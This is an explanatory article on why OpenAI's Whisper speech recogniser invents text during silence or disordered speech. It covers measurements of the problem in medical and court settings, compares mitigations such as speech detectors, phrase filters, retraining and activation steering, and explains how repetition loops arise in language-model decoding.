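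Another comparison suggests that pauses don't fully explain the disparity. The researchers matched segments on speaking speed and non-vocal share as well as on the speakers' attributes, which left 2,352 segments. This should have shrunk the disparity if pauses caused it, but the rates were about 2% for aphasia and 0.6% for the control group (p = 0.0038). The paper prints these rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but 0.02% of 2,352 segments would be less than one.

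If the online service padded its input to 30 seconds, as the released program does, the total amount of silence can't be the cause either. An average control segment would then reach the model with 23.5 seconds without speech, including the padding, and an average aphasia segment with 21.3. Noise in a real pause may matter more than blank padding. Halting or unclear speech may also give the model weak evidence even while someone is talking, so that its prior has more influence on the text.

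### What the comparison of two runs misses

The method detects invented text only if it changes between runs. If Whisper ends a segment with "thank you for watching" in both the April and May runs, the program doesn't flag it. Koenecke and colleagues say their count is probably too low for this reason.

It could be much too low, because stock phrases are common among the inventions in real speech, as they were in the audio without speech that Barański and colleagues tested. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) later studied earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. Annotators listened to 3,611 short recordings and marked words in the transcripts of seven recognisers that matched nothing in the sound. On average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions. "You", "okay" and "thank you" were among the most common.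 If stock phrases made up a similar share of the inventions in the interviews, and came out the same in both runs, the comparison missed more than half of the inventions.

Requiring the transcript to be longer than the real speech excludes cases in which a shorter invention replaces the speech. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Whisper-large-v3 turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you."

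Short, repeatable phrases are mostly harmless, so the harmful share of all inventions is probably below 38%. The effect on the gap between the groups is less clear. The two runs were 32 days apart for the control group and five days apart for the speakers with aphasia. If OpenAI changed the service during April, the control group's transcripts had more opportunity to differ, and the method would have caught more of that group's inventions, making the gap look smaller than it was.

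### Why the wording changed

Whisper's invented sentences varied from day to day even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should give the same text every time. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling. That could explain why it adds fluent text, but not why the added text changes.

Retries at higher temperatures could explain why some invented sentences change from run to run, because sampling produces a different text each time. This explanation fits the odd recipe instructions, which a model would probably give a low probability after a remark about peanut butter. It also fits the stock phrases, which are probable enough to pass the checks at temperature zero and so come out the same in every run.

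A fixed temperature of zero rules out retries in the released program, but the online service may have treated zero as the starting point and raised the temperature when a check failed. An update between the runs, or small rounding differences between servers, could also have changed the text. Running one fixed version of Whisper on the same segments with and without retries would show how much retries contribute.

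Retries would not explain why the segments fail, since the program samples only after the attempt at temperature zero has failed a check. The set of failed segments also varied much less between runs than the wording did. A segment that failed in one run failed in the other about 80% of the time.

In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to the service again, and 12 still came back with invented text. Nine of these were from speakers with aphasia. The spring runs had failed on an average of 156 of the same segments, so luck can't explain the drop. The researchers credit updates that OpenAI made in late November. In the preprint, they specifically named a new option for skipping silence, but in the published version they say they didn't use it.

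The fall from 187 to 12 may overstate the improvement because it covers only old failures. The researchers also reran 250 segments drawn at random from the whole collection and found one new invention. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate there would be about 50 new failures among the 13,140 segments, roughly four times the number of old ones that remained.

### Do other recognisers invent text?

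Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through two Google recognisers and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. None invented comparable text, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

The result shows that some recognisers can process these recordings without inventing text. It doesn't measure how often the rivals invent text in general, because the researchers chose the segments because Whisper had failed on them, and a rival might fail on other recordings. If a rival invented text in 1.4% of segments, and its failures were unrelated to Whisper's, it would still have about a 7% chance of inventing none in these 187.

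A fairer test uses recordings that were not selected because one system made mistakes on them. For *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2025) read 200 dental records aloud and ran the recordings through ten systems. Whisper-large-v2 invented text in 57 of them (28.5%). DigitalTCO, a transcription tool for dentists, did so in one, and the other eight systems did so in none. Finding no invented text in 200 records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

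The 28.5% is far higher than the rate in the AphasiaBank study, but each record lasted nearly two minutes, while an average interview segment lasted ten seconds. If each of the 57 records contained one invention, Whisper produced about 2.6 inventions per hundred ten-second stretches. Some were requests to subscribe to a channel. Others were statements about fillings or missing teeth, plausible enough that a dentist could easily miss the error.

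Other recognisers do invent text when the speech is difficult, so by 2026, at least, the problem was not specific to OpenAI. Barański and colleagues found that Nvidia's Parakeet invented text in 33.7% of their earnings-call recordings, its Canary-1B in 33.6% and Whisper-large-v3 in 23.8%. These rates are far above normal because the researchers selected, from 57,390 segments, those on which the seven recognisers disagreed most. Even if none of the other segments contained an invention or a loop, Parakeet would have produced one in 2.1% of the total and Whisper-large-v3 in 1.5%. Parakeet's inventions were mostly minor, and ten phrases made up 83% of them.

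### Why an average word error rate hides invented sentences

The word error rate counts an invented word the same as a misheard one. The AphasiaBank segments contain roughly 189,000 words, so if each invention were ten words long, all the inventions in a single run would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the rate. A recogniser that invented no sentences but misheard one more word in a hundred would score worse.

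Readers can often correct a misheard word. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which most readers would recognise as "orchestra violins". An invented sentence may give readers no sign that it is wrong, and it can change what they think of the speaker.

Recordings with nearly the same word error rate can therefore have very different amounts of invented text:

| Recogniser and recordings | Word error rate | Recordings with invented text |
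|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2, dental records | 11.0% (median) | 28.5% |
| Google Medical, the same dental records | 11.0% (median) | 0% |
| Whisper-large-v3, medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper-large-v3, US Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |

The top two rows are medians from O'Kane and colleagues, and medians are little guide to the worst recordings. The difference is clearer at the upper quartile, where a quarter of Whisper's transcripts had a word error rate above 21.1% and a quarter of Google Medical's had one above 15.9%.

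The bottom two rows, from Atwany and colleagues, are less reliable because a language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each transcript contained a hallucination by comparing it with the correct text. Its judgments matched a human's 60% of the time, while two humans agreed 71% of the time. The model was also given only text, not audio, so it could mistake a mishearing for an invention. Atwany and colleagues give "What about Erasmus?" as an example of a hallucination, but the speaker was talking about having had asthma, and the sound probably suggested the name. The 15.4% for the Supreme Court therefore doesn't measure how often Whisper invented sentences while nobody was speaking.

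Checking only transcripts with high error rates can miss invented text. Barański and colleagues found an invention in a transcript with a word error rate of 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen.

### Hospitals and courts

The problem reached a wider public in October 2024, when the Associated Press published *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). The article reported that hospitals were still using Whisper. According to AP figures repeated by Healthcare Brew (2024), about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used it to document conversations with patients. Burke told PBS that the reporters had spoken to more than a dozen engineers and researchers. OpenAI replied that it took the issue seriously and was working to improve the model.

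Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the news report is not fully independent of the study. The number of clinicians also doesn't indicate how often an invented sentence stayed in a patient's record. Estimating that would require comparing the records with the original audio and counting the inventions clinicians had failed to correct.

Later clinical studies describe the same behaviour, usually in passing. *Evaluating large language model performance and reliability in scoring picture description tasks* (2026) used Whisper-large-v3 with voice activity detection on recordings of people describing pictures. The researchers still found repeated phrases, and speech transcribed from background chatter that contained no speech, but they did not count these errors. In *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls* (2026), a study of parkinsonism, the researchers cut silences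 longer than five seconds and deleted repeated phrases before their analysis. Any repetition the model invented would otherwise have been analysed as the patient's speech.

The best-documented errors in court transcripts so far are of kinds other than invented sentences. In *U.S. v. Smith*, a criminal case in Michigan, the government supplied an AI transcript in which the suspect said, "But I need to have an attorney here." The judge listened to the recording and heard the suspect ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" Patrice explains in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (2026) that the difference matters because a suspect must ask for a lawyer unambiguously. Whisper's invented sentences raise the same problem, because a judge who has only the transcript can't tell which sentences the suspect spoke.

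In July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals complained that a trial transcript contained wrong names and attributed statements to the wrong people, and it suspected generative AI. According to the Language Log post *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), the court reporter almost certainly used speech recognition and failed to correct the draft. None of the errors the court listed was an invented sentence.

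The *Research and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Courts Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from March, would create a task force to assess the accuracy of speech recognition in courts. The bill also addresses whether the technology alters what people with speech impediments, accents or dialects say in a courtroom.

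## Methods that stop Whisper from inventing text

Developers can cut silence out of a recording before Whisper transcribes it, delete suspicious phrases from the transcript afterwards, or alter the model so that it produces less text from noise. All of these methods can also remove words that someone spoke. A program that returned an empty transcript for every recording would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of errors on real speech. Researchers use the word error rate for this, or the false rejection rate, which is the share of speech segments that a program wrongly discards as non-speech.

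### Cutting out the silence first

A voice activity detector checks short pieces of a recording for speech, and a program then joins the pieces that contain speech and passes only those to Whisper. If the detector works, Whisper never receives the silence, so its own conservative rule for detecting silence no longer matters.

Barański and colleagues compared two free detectors, Silero and WebRTC, with other remedies. They took recordings with about ten seconds of speech and added up to 30 seconds of noise before the speech, after it or on both sides. In a second version, the noise also ran underneath the speech. They built this test in a similar way to their earlier experiments, which used speech that Whisper had transcribed without error, so nearly all the word errors below come from the added noise or the remedy.

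| Remedy | Recordings with a detected hallucination | Word error rate, noise beside the speech | Word error rate, noise also under the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping silences over 20 seconds | 14.6% | 39.8% | 53.7% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% | 21.1% |
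| Silero, then removing loops and listed phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% |

(The first column of percentages is for noise beside the speech.)

Without a remedy, the word error rate exceeds 100%, although only about one recording in five had a detected hallucination. The rate is so high because loops of repeated text add many wrong words. If a transcript should have 25 words and Whisper adds a loop of 200, that recording alone has an error rate of at least 800%.

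The Silero detector reduced the word error rate to 8.0%, but the WebRTC detector reduced it only to 68.3%, a worse result than with Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences.

Wang and colleagues cite a much worse result for Silero, which correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 short environmental sounds. They conclude that it could let through up to 40% of pure noise.

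The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 61% is a score per clip, and a clip fails if the detector marks any part of it as speech. Suppose a detector judges a five-second clip in 150 pieces and wrongly marks one piece in 300 as speech. If the mistakes are independent, only 61% of clips pass, even though the detector removes 99.7% of the noise. In the test by Barański and colleagues, a wrongly marked piece is left next to ten seconds of real speech and matters only if Whisper writes something for it. ESC-50 is also difficult because it includes coughing, laughter and crying babies, which resemble speech more than engine noise does.

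Testing the detector and Whisper together is more informative than either figure. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran WhisperX, a program that puts a detector in front of Whisper, on three collections of noise, one of which was part of ESC-50. WhisperX produced text for 5.24% of the clips on average, against about 47% for Whisper-large-v3 alone. Its rate is far below 40%, though it may not have used the same detector or settings as the 61% test. WhisperX rejected none of the speech in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and had a word error rate of 2.67% on the clean test set.

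Audiobook readers speak clearly and close to the microphone, so LibriSpeech is a poor test for patients who mumble. *Why Whisper invents words during silence, and how to stop it* (Popular AI, 2026) recommends trying a speech detector first and testing that it keeps quiet voices. A detector also won't remove a television or a conversation in the next room, because both contain speech. Programs usually keep short pauses to avoid cutting words in half, so Whisper still receives some of the gaps in halting speech.

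### Deleting known phrases afterwards

Whisper's inventions repeat so often that a list of them can serve as a filter. Barański and colleagues compiled theirs from Whisper's output on their 301,317 recordings without speech. They kept a phrase if it appeared more than four times and a separate language model rated it as improbable in ordinary English. The second condition keeps the filter from removing common expressions. The list therefore omits the most frequent invention, "thank you" (24.8% of the invented transcripts), but includes "thanks for watching" (10.3%).

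The 0.0% in the table follows from how the researchers counted hallucinations. They counted one whenever a transcript contained a loop or a phrase from the list, and the method deletes both. Any other invented text stays in the transcript and affects only the word error rate, so that rate is the fair measure. It was 17.1% with this method, about twice the 8.0% with Silero. The list still helps when added to Silero, where it lowered the rate to 6.5%.

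A phrase list helped much less in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's test. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noise, it reduced the share of clips with any text in the transcript from 76.08% to 75.41%. They had compiled the list from only 1,200 clips of other sounds, so a longer one might work better. But city noise is a hard case for any list, because Whisper's most common output there is "so", and a filter that deleted every "so" would also remove it from real speech.

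A very long list also matches text from clips that contain speech. Zolkepli merged four public collections into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without speech, 53.6% of Whisper-large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, but so did roughly a fifth of its outputs for clips with speech from the same source. Zolkepli concludes that a list works once the program has detected that nobody is speaking. But at that point the program could discard the text without a list.

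Barański and colleagues suggest a further check for doubtful cases. A second speech model aligns the suspicious phrase with the audio. If the alignment makes individual speech sounds improbable, or far too long or too short, the phrase is probably invented. This check would keep a real "thanks for watching", but it would require processing the audio again.

### Changing Whisper's settings

Changing the threshold on the no-speech probability had a large effect with the medium-sized Whisper, but it does very little with Whisper-large-v3. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5, the average share of noise clips for which the model produced text fell from about 47% to 46%, evidently because few clips had a probability between the two values.

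Beam size matters more than one might expect. Barański and colleagues varied it on speech with added noise. With a beam of one, they detected a hallucination in 19.5% of recordings, and with a beam of five in 28.2%. Multiplying these rates by the share of each kind gives the following:

| Beam size | Recordings with a loop | Recordings with a listed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

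The wider beam search tripled the number of stock phrases, probably because they are such likely text, and it did not reduce the loops. OpenAI's command-line tool uses a beam size of five by default, so lowering it can remove some of the invented text, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary speech.

If one bad segment starts a loop that lasts for minutes, Popular AI recommends turning off the option that gives Whisper the preceding text as context. The guide treats the no-speech threshold as a secondary defence.

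Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models to many users at once, offers neither Whisper's thresholds nor the option to drop the preceding text. He overstates the problem when he argues that detectors and phrase lists disappear on such systems too, because both are separate programs that a company can run before and after any server.

### Retraining on noise

Wang and colleagues made Calm-Whisper by retraining Whisper-large-v3 on 105 hours of noise and music, with an empty transcript as the correct answer for every clip. They trained only the three attention-head positions in the decoder whose removal had reduced invented text the most, and froze the rest of the model. The share of UrbanSound8K clips for which the model produced text fell from 99.97% to 69.79% after three passes through the training data, and to 15.51% after five. The number of inventions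 longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, the word error rate rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%.

After the entire decoder was retrained on the same data, only 0.01% of the noise clips still produced text, but the word error rate on speech was 100%. The retrained decoder had probably learned to return nothing, which gives a 100% error rate because every spoken word counts as missing. Every training example had the same correct answer, so nothing in the training penalised the model for ignoring speech.

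Freezing most of the model and stopping training after five passes both limited this damage, because the word error rate began to climb faster after the fifth pass. But Wang and colleagues chose both the heads and the number of passes using the same noise clips they report on, so Calm-Whisper may invent text for more than 15.51% of unfamiliar noise clips. LibriSpeech consists of complete sentences, so it can't show whether Calm-Whisper still transcribes a faint "yes", or a "thank you" that somebody really said.

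Zolkepli tested this second point. He trained 33 pairs of models from Whisper-large-v3. Both members of a pair learned from noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, plus some ordinary speech. One member also learned from 22,845 synthetic recordings in which a computer voice speaks Whisper's stock phrases, with the phrase as the correct transcript. That model can't rely on suppressing "thanks for watching" everywhere, because the phrase is sometimes right, and it has to use the sound to decide. The pair that contains what Zolkepli considers the best model came out as follows:

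| Version of Whisper-large-v3 | Noise clips with words | Spoken stock phrases transcribed | Word error rate, LibriSpeech | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Retrained without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Retrained with the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |

The version without the spoken phrases invents fewer words, but it fails on almost half of the phrases when somebody speaks them. Both versions have the same English word error rate, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem. This was one of only two pairs in which the version without the phrases invented fewer words. In the other 31, adding the phrases also reduced the number of invented words.

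Zolkepli collected the noise clips by searching for audio in which Silero found no speech but Whisper-large-v3 still wrote words. The original model's 99.9% follows from that choice, and Silero would have removed all of these clips before Whisper could transcribe them. The spoken phrases also added far more multilingual speech to the training data and reduced the share of examples with an empty answer from 77% to 47%, so any 22,845 short utterances may have helped as much. Training a third set of models on spoken phrases that Whisper does not invent would show whether they do.

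Zolkepli's results also seem to contradict Calm-Whisper. Retraining only the attention parts of the model hardly reduced the invented text, and also retraining the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, helped. In Calm-Whisper, Wang and colleagues retrained only attention heads and still removed most of the invented text. The amount of training may explain the difference. Their five passes covered roughly 100,000 clips, all of them noise, while each of Zolkepli's models saw 16,000 clips, some of them speech.

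### Correcting the model while it runs

Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and alter the numbers that pass between its layers during transcription. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, from June 2026, does this in the encoder, which describes each moment of sound with 1,280 numbers. Each number usually reflects several properties of the sound. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the 1,280 numbers into a list of 10,240 and then back again. Only 50 entries in the longer list are nonzero at any moment, and each entry should correspond to a more specific property.

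Researchers trained a simple classifier to tell noise clips that produce text from those that don't, then identified the entries in its input that it relied on most. During transcription, they shifted the top ten entries toward "no text", each by five times its average size. Doing this in the encoder's last layer reduced the share of noise clips that produced text from 86.88% to 29.03%. A gentler shift in two layers reduced it to 27.33%, the figure in the paper's summary.

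The second layer is not worth adding. It cuts invented text by another 1.7 percentage points, but the word error rate on clean English speech, originally 2.11%, rises to 3.70% with two layers, compared with 2.38% with one. The character error rate on Chinese speech rises from about 10% to around 40% with one layer and 60% or more with two. The researchers think this is partly because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Some of the test noise also came from a collection that they had not filtered to remove voices, so a few of the suppressed transcripts may have been correct.

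Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala intervene in the decoder instead. They ran 1,200 noise clips through Whisper and recorded the decoder's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers passes on to the next. They paired clips that had produced text with clips that had not, and subtracted one hidden state from the other. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then found the few directions in which the pairs differed most. During transcription they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions:

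h̃ = h − α (h Bᵀ) B

Here h is the hidden state, the rows of B are the directions, and α sets how much to remove. For example, if h is (3, 4) and the single direction is (1, 0), then h Bᵀ is 3. Setting α = 1 changes the state to (0, 4), and α = 0.5 changes it to (1.5, 4). For Whisper-large-v3, the researchers chose four directions in layer 28 of the 32-layer decoder, with α = 1.

The projection works mainly by raising the no-speech probability of noise, so more clips cross the 0.6 threshold and the program discards their text. OpenAI's rule discards text only if its log-probability is also low, so more invented text would presumably remain under that rule.

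The always-on version applies the projection to every segment. The gated version first transcribes a segment normally and repeats the transcription with the projection only if the original no-speech probability was at least 0.05. Most clear speech stays below that threshold, so it keeps its normal transcription.

All of these methods have results for Whisper-large-v3 on the UrbanSound8K noise clips and on LibriSpeech:

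| Method | Noise clips with text, before and after | Word error rate, clean speech, before and after | Word error rate, harder speech, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm-Whisper | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Encoder steering, one layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Encoder steering, two layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
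| Gated projection | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |
| Always-on projection | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |

The "before" figures differ because the researchers counted differently, so ranking the methods by their "after" figures would be misleading. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compare their 2.74% with Calm-Whisper's 15.51%, but applying their no-speech filter to Calm-Whisper could only lower its rate. The methods are easier to compare on speech, where Calm-Whisper harms transcription the least by a wide margin.

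Nearly all the errors that the projection adds come from lost segments. On clean speech, the gated version discards 2.86% of segments and the always-on version 10.50%, and each lost segment counts as a run of missing words. Word error rates rise by somewhat less, 2.1 and 8.9 percentage points, which suggests that the lost segments are shorter than average. Short answers such as "yes" and "no" may therefore be the most likely to be lost.

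### What 10,000 segments would look like

The projection's drawback is easier to judge as a number of segments. A program might cut a day of recorded calls into 10,000 segments, 2,000 of them without speech. The rates for noise come from UrbanSound8K and the rates for speech from LibriSpeech. Real calls would mix noise and speech over the same telephone line, so this example is only a rough guide.

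| Version of Whisper-large-v3 | Segments with invented text, out of 2,000 | Speech segments lost, out of 8,000 | Range in the final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,522 | almost none | 0–3 |
| Gated projection | 55 | 148 | 112–229 |
| Always-on projection | 17 | 775 | 840–918 |

The 148 and 775 correspond to false rejection rates of 1.85% and 9.69%, which the researchers measured on the recordings they used to choose their settings. The last column uses the rates from the two LibriSpeech test sets they had held out.

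The gated version removes 1,467 inventions and loses 148 real segments, about one for every ten inventions removed. The always-on version removes another 38 inventions but loses another 627 real segments, about 16.5 for each extra invention removed.

Which version works best depends on how many segments contain no speech. If losing a segment is as bad as inventing one, the gated version is better than unmodified Whisper once about 2.5% of segments contain no speech. The always-on version is better than the gated one only above about 81%. A device recording a mostly empty room could reach that share, but a call centre would not. A lost segment is sometimes less harmful than an invented one, especially if the program keeps the audio and flags the segment for a person to check, as Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala recommend.

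By the same calculation, WhisperX would invent text in 105 of the 2,000 segments, at its average rate of 5.24%, and lose none of the speech. The gated projection, which averages 4.09% over the same three collections, would invent text in 82 segments, 23 fewer than WhisperX, but lose about 148 segments of speech. The projection therefore makes sense mainly where a detector cannot be used.

### Recognisers that learn to return nothing

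Developers can train newer recognisers on audio without speech from the start. For Canary-1B-v2, NVIDIA added 36,000 hours of such audio, about 2% of the training data, and paired it with empty transcripts (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025, *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*). Whisper had transcribed much of the speech data, and the team wanted to keep the new model from learning Whisper's inventions. They took the clips without speech from those their filters had removed from that data. They also assigned languages to these clips at random, so that the model, unlike Whisper, would learn to return nothing whichever language the user had chosen.

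Canary still produces text from noise. The model's public description, NVIDIA's *Canary 1B v2*, reports 134.7 characters per minute on 48 hours of MUSAN, a collection that includes music and noise. Someone speaking English at 150 words per minute produces about 900 characters per minute, so Canary writes about 15% as much as it would for continuous speech. The average could come from a little text throughout the recordings or from a few very long repetitions, and if the music includes singing, some of the text may be real lyrics. The figure isn't comparable with those in the Whisper studies, which report the share of clips that produce text.

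Canary can still transcribe speech in noise after the training. Its word error rate is 2.18% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 5.08% when NVIDIA adds noise as loud as the speech.

OpenAI reports progress too, but without absolute rates. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) describes an internal test with background noise and stretches of silence. The December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's previous transcription models. That would mean the previous models had already cut Whisper's rate by about two thirds. If Whisper v2 invented text for half of the test clips, the new model would still do so for 5%. Salama doesn't explain what changed in the training. Neowin's *OpenAI announces next-generation audio models to power voice agents* attributes the earlier models' improvement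 to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its output, and to further training on varied audio.

A newer model can also invent more text than its predecessor. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* describes tests on television news, which has many short musical interludes. Google's original Chirp model ignored the music, but the output of its successor, Chirp 2, was often full of invented, repeated text like Whisper's.

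### Which remedy for which recording

For anyone who runs Whisper on their own recordings, a good speech detector is the best first step. It has the strongest evidence behind it, barely reduces accuracy on clear speech, and doesn't require access to the model's internals. NVIDIA uses a detector even with a newer recogniser, running Silero in front of a Parakeet model, a smaller relative of Canary. Removing loops from the transcript afterwards takes little compute and rarely harms real speech, because few people repeat a sentence many times in a row.

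Which phrases are safe to delete depends on the kind of recording. Barański and colleagues suggest deleting every "subtitles by …" from a doctor's dictation, where nobody would say it. In transcripts of online videos, "thanks for watching" is worth keeping because speakers usually do say it.

A retrained model is the better choice when a phone app or live service cannot fit an additional processing stage. Training on both silence and spoken stock phrases suits recordings with many short replies, because a model trained only on noise may delete those replies. Steering and projection require access to the model's internal values, which most online services don't provide. Encoder steering in its current form is unsuitable for Chinese.

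Courts and hospitals have a reason not to delete anything automatically, because a missing "no" can change a statement as much as an invented sentence can. The detector can instead mark the passages where it found no speech, and a person can listen to them and decide whether the text belongs in the record.

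## Why language models fall into repetition loops

Whisper's decoder sometimes repeats the same phrase, and language models do this without audio input. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed that such "degenerate" text depends strongly on the decoding method. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

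| Text | Share ending in a loop | Typical probability of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 8% |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 67% |
| Beam search, 16 texts at a time | 28.94% | 68% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 4% |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 8% |

(The last column is the geometric mean, which follows from the perplexities in the paper.)

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling. This method ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their total probability reaches p, and samples only from those.

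Nearly three quarters of the texts from greedy decoding ended in a loop. Beam search looped less often, partly because its texts were shorter. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over with a beam width of 32, and ended the text at once with a width of 64 or more. People often choose words to which the model gives a low probability. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because writers avoid stating the obvious, so a text made only of predictable words is unlike anything a person would write.

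### Each copy makes the next one likelier

Holtzman and colleagues also noticed that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in *Learning to Break the Loop*. For example, they compared the probability a model gives "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", and kept adding copies of the sentence, up to 100.

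Researchers repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, and measured the probability that a model trained on Wikipedia articles gave to each token. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability then rose with almost every further copy until it levelled off. Even the random strings became more probable when repeated.

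Sentences that were probable to begin with rose in probability faster and reached a higher level. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it is designed to produce probable sentences. But the researchers inserted the copies themselves, so the experiment better explains why a loop continues than why it starts.

Newer models behave the same way. For *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. By the end, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop ranged from about 400 to one in Llama-3.2-3B to about 66 million to one in Gemma-2-9B. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) describes the same rapid climb in pruned models, from which engineers have removed some of the parameters.

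### The model's own words as evidence

When a model is given a sentence to translate, each source word makes particular words in the translation likely, and these compete with a repeat of the last phrase. If the prompt is nearly empty, the last sentence the model wrote may be the most specific clue to what comes next. Once the text contains two copies of a line, it resembles a song lyric, a log file or a form, where a third copy is quite likely. This fits Kwon and Zou's results with near-empty openings, where almost every loop ran to the length limit.

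According to *Circular Reasoning* (2026), the attention of reasoning models concentrates on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. When copies of the same passage fill the recent text, those copies receive even more attention, and the model becomes more confident in the next one.

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) reports the share of words that belong to a word pair occurring more than once in the same text. With greedy decoding, the share was 5.1% for a model that translated sentences, which are a rich input, and 91.7% for a model that continued from words in a dictionary, which are a poor one. The comparison is rough because the models differed and the translations were probably much shorter, which leaves less room for repeats. Still, the gap is in the direction we would expect if a rich input protects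 against loops.

A model can also lack the knowledge to continue. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Loops to Oops* by asking models for more facts than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Pythia-12B, an open model, almost always gave correct answers first, then made-up ones, and then repeated earlier answers.

The researchers also asked for lists of works by people who don't exist, where no answer could be right. None of the Pythia models declined. The smaller ones mostly repeated themselves, and the larger ones invented more. Invented items accounted for about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. The requirement to list 25 items pushed the models to keep going, but when the researchers dropped that requirement from the general-knowledge questions, the larger models still repeated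 less and invented more than the smaller ones.

### A loop that climbs from 0.3 to 0.9

An invented example shows how decoding can keep a model repeating a line as repetition becomes more likely. Suppose a model has written a line once and gives a second copy a probability of 0.3. The probability of another copy rises to 0.6 after two copies and 0.9 after three or more. The remaining probability is spread over other lines, at about 0.01 each. For simplicity, the decoding program chooses a whole line at a time.

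| Copies so far | Probability of another copy | Chance of leaving, greedy | Chance of leaving, sampling | Chance of leaving, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 or more | 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Greedy decoding never leaves the loop, because the copy is the most probable line from the start, even when its probability is only 0.3. If another line had a probability of 0.4 at the first step, greedy decoding would choose that line and the loop would never begin. When the copy's probability is 0.6, no other line can be chosen, since none can have a probability above 0.4.

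Sampling reaches three copies with a probability of 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, and then writes nine more on average before it stops repeating. Top-p sampling reaches three copies slightly more often, in 22% of cases, and then never stops. At that point, another copy alone has 90% of the probability, so the method discards every alternative.

Chen and Wang proved that, for p above one half, top-p sampling cannot leave a loop at a given token exactly when the probability of continuing the loop reaches p. They call this a lock. A complete lock requires the probability of every token in the repeated line to reach p. Half of the sentences reached a complete lock within 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. With p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the test passages were still locked in the last ten copies, while none were locked under sampling from the full probabilities.

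A real line contains many tokens, and the model can leave the loop at any of them. If each token in a ten-token line continues the loop with a probability of 0.9, the model completes another copy only 35% of the time. For the model to complete it 90% of the time, the probability for each token must be about 0.99, or odds of about 99 to one. The measured odds of 400 to one and more are far above that.

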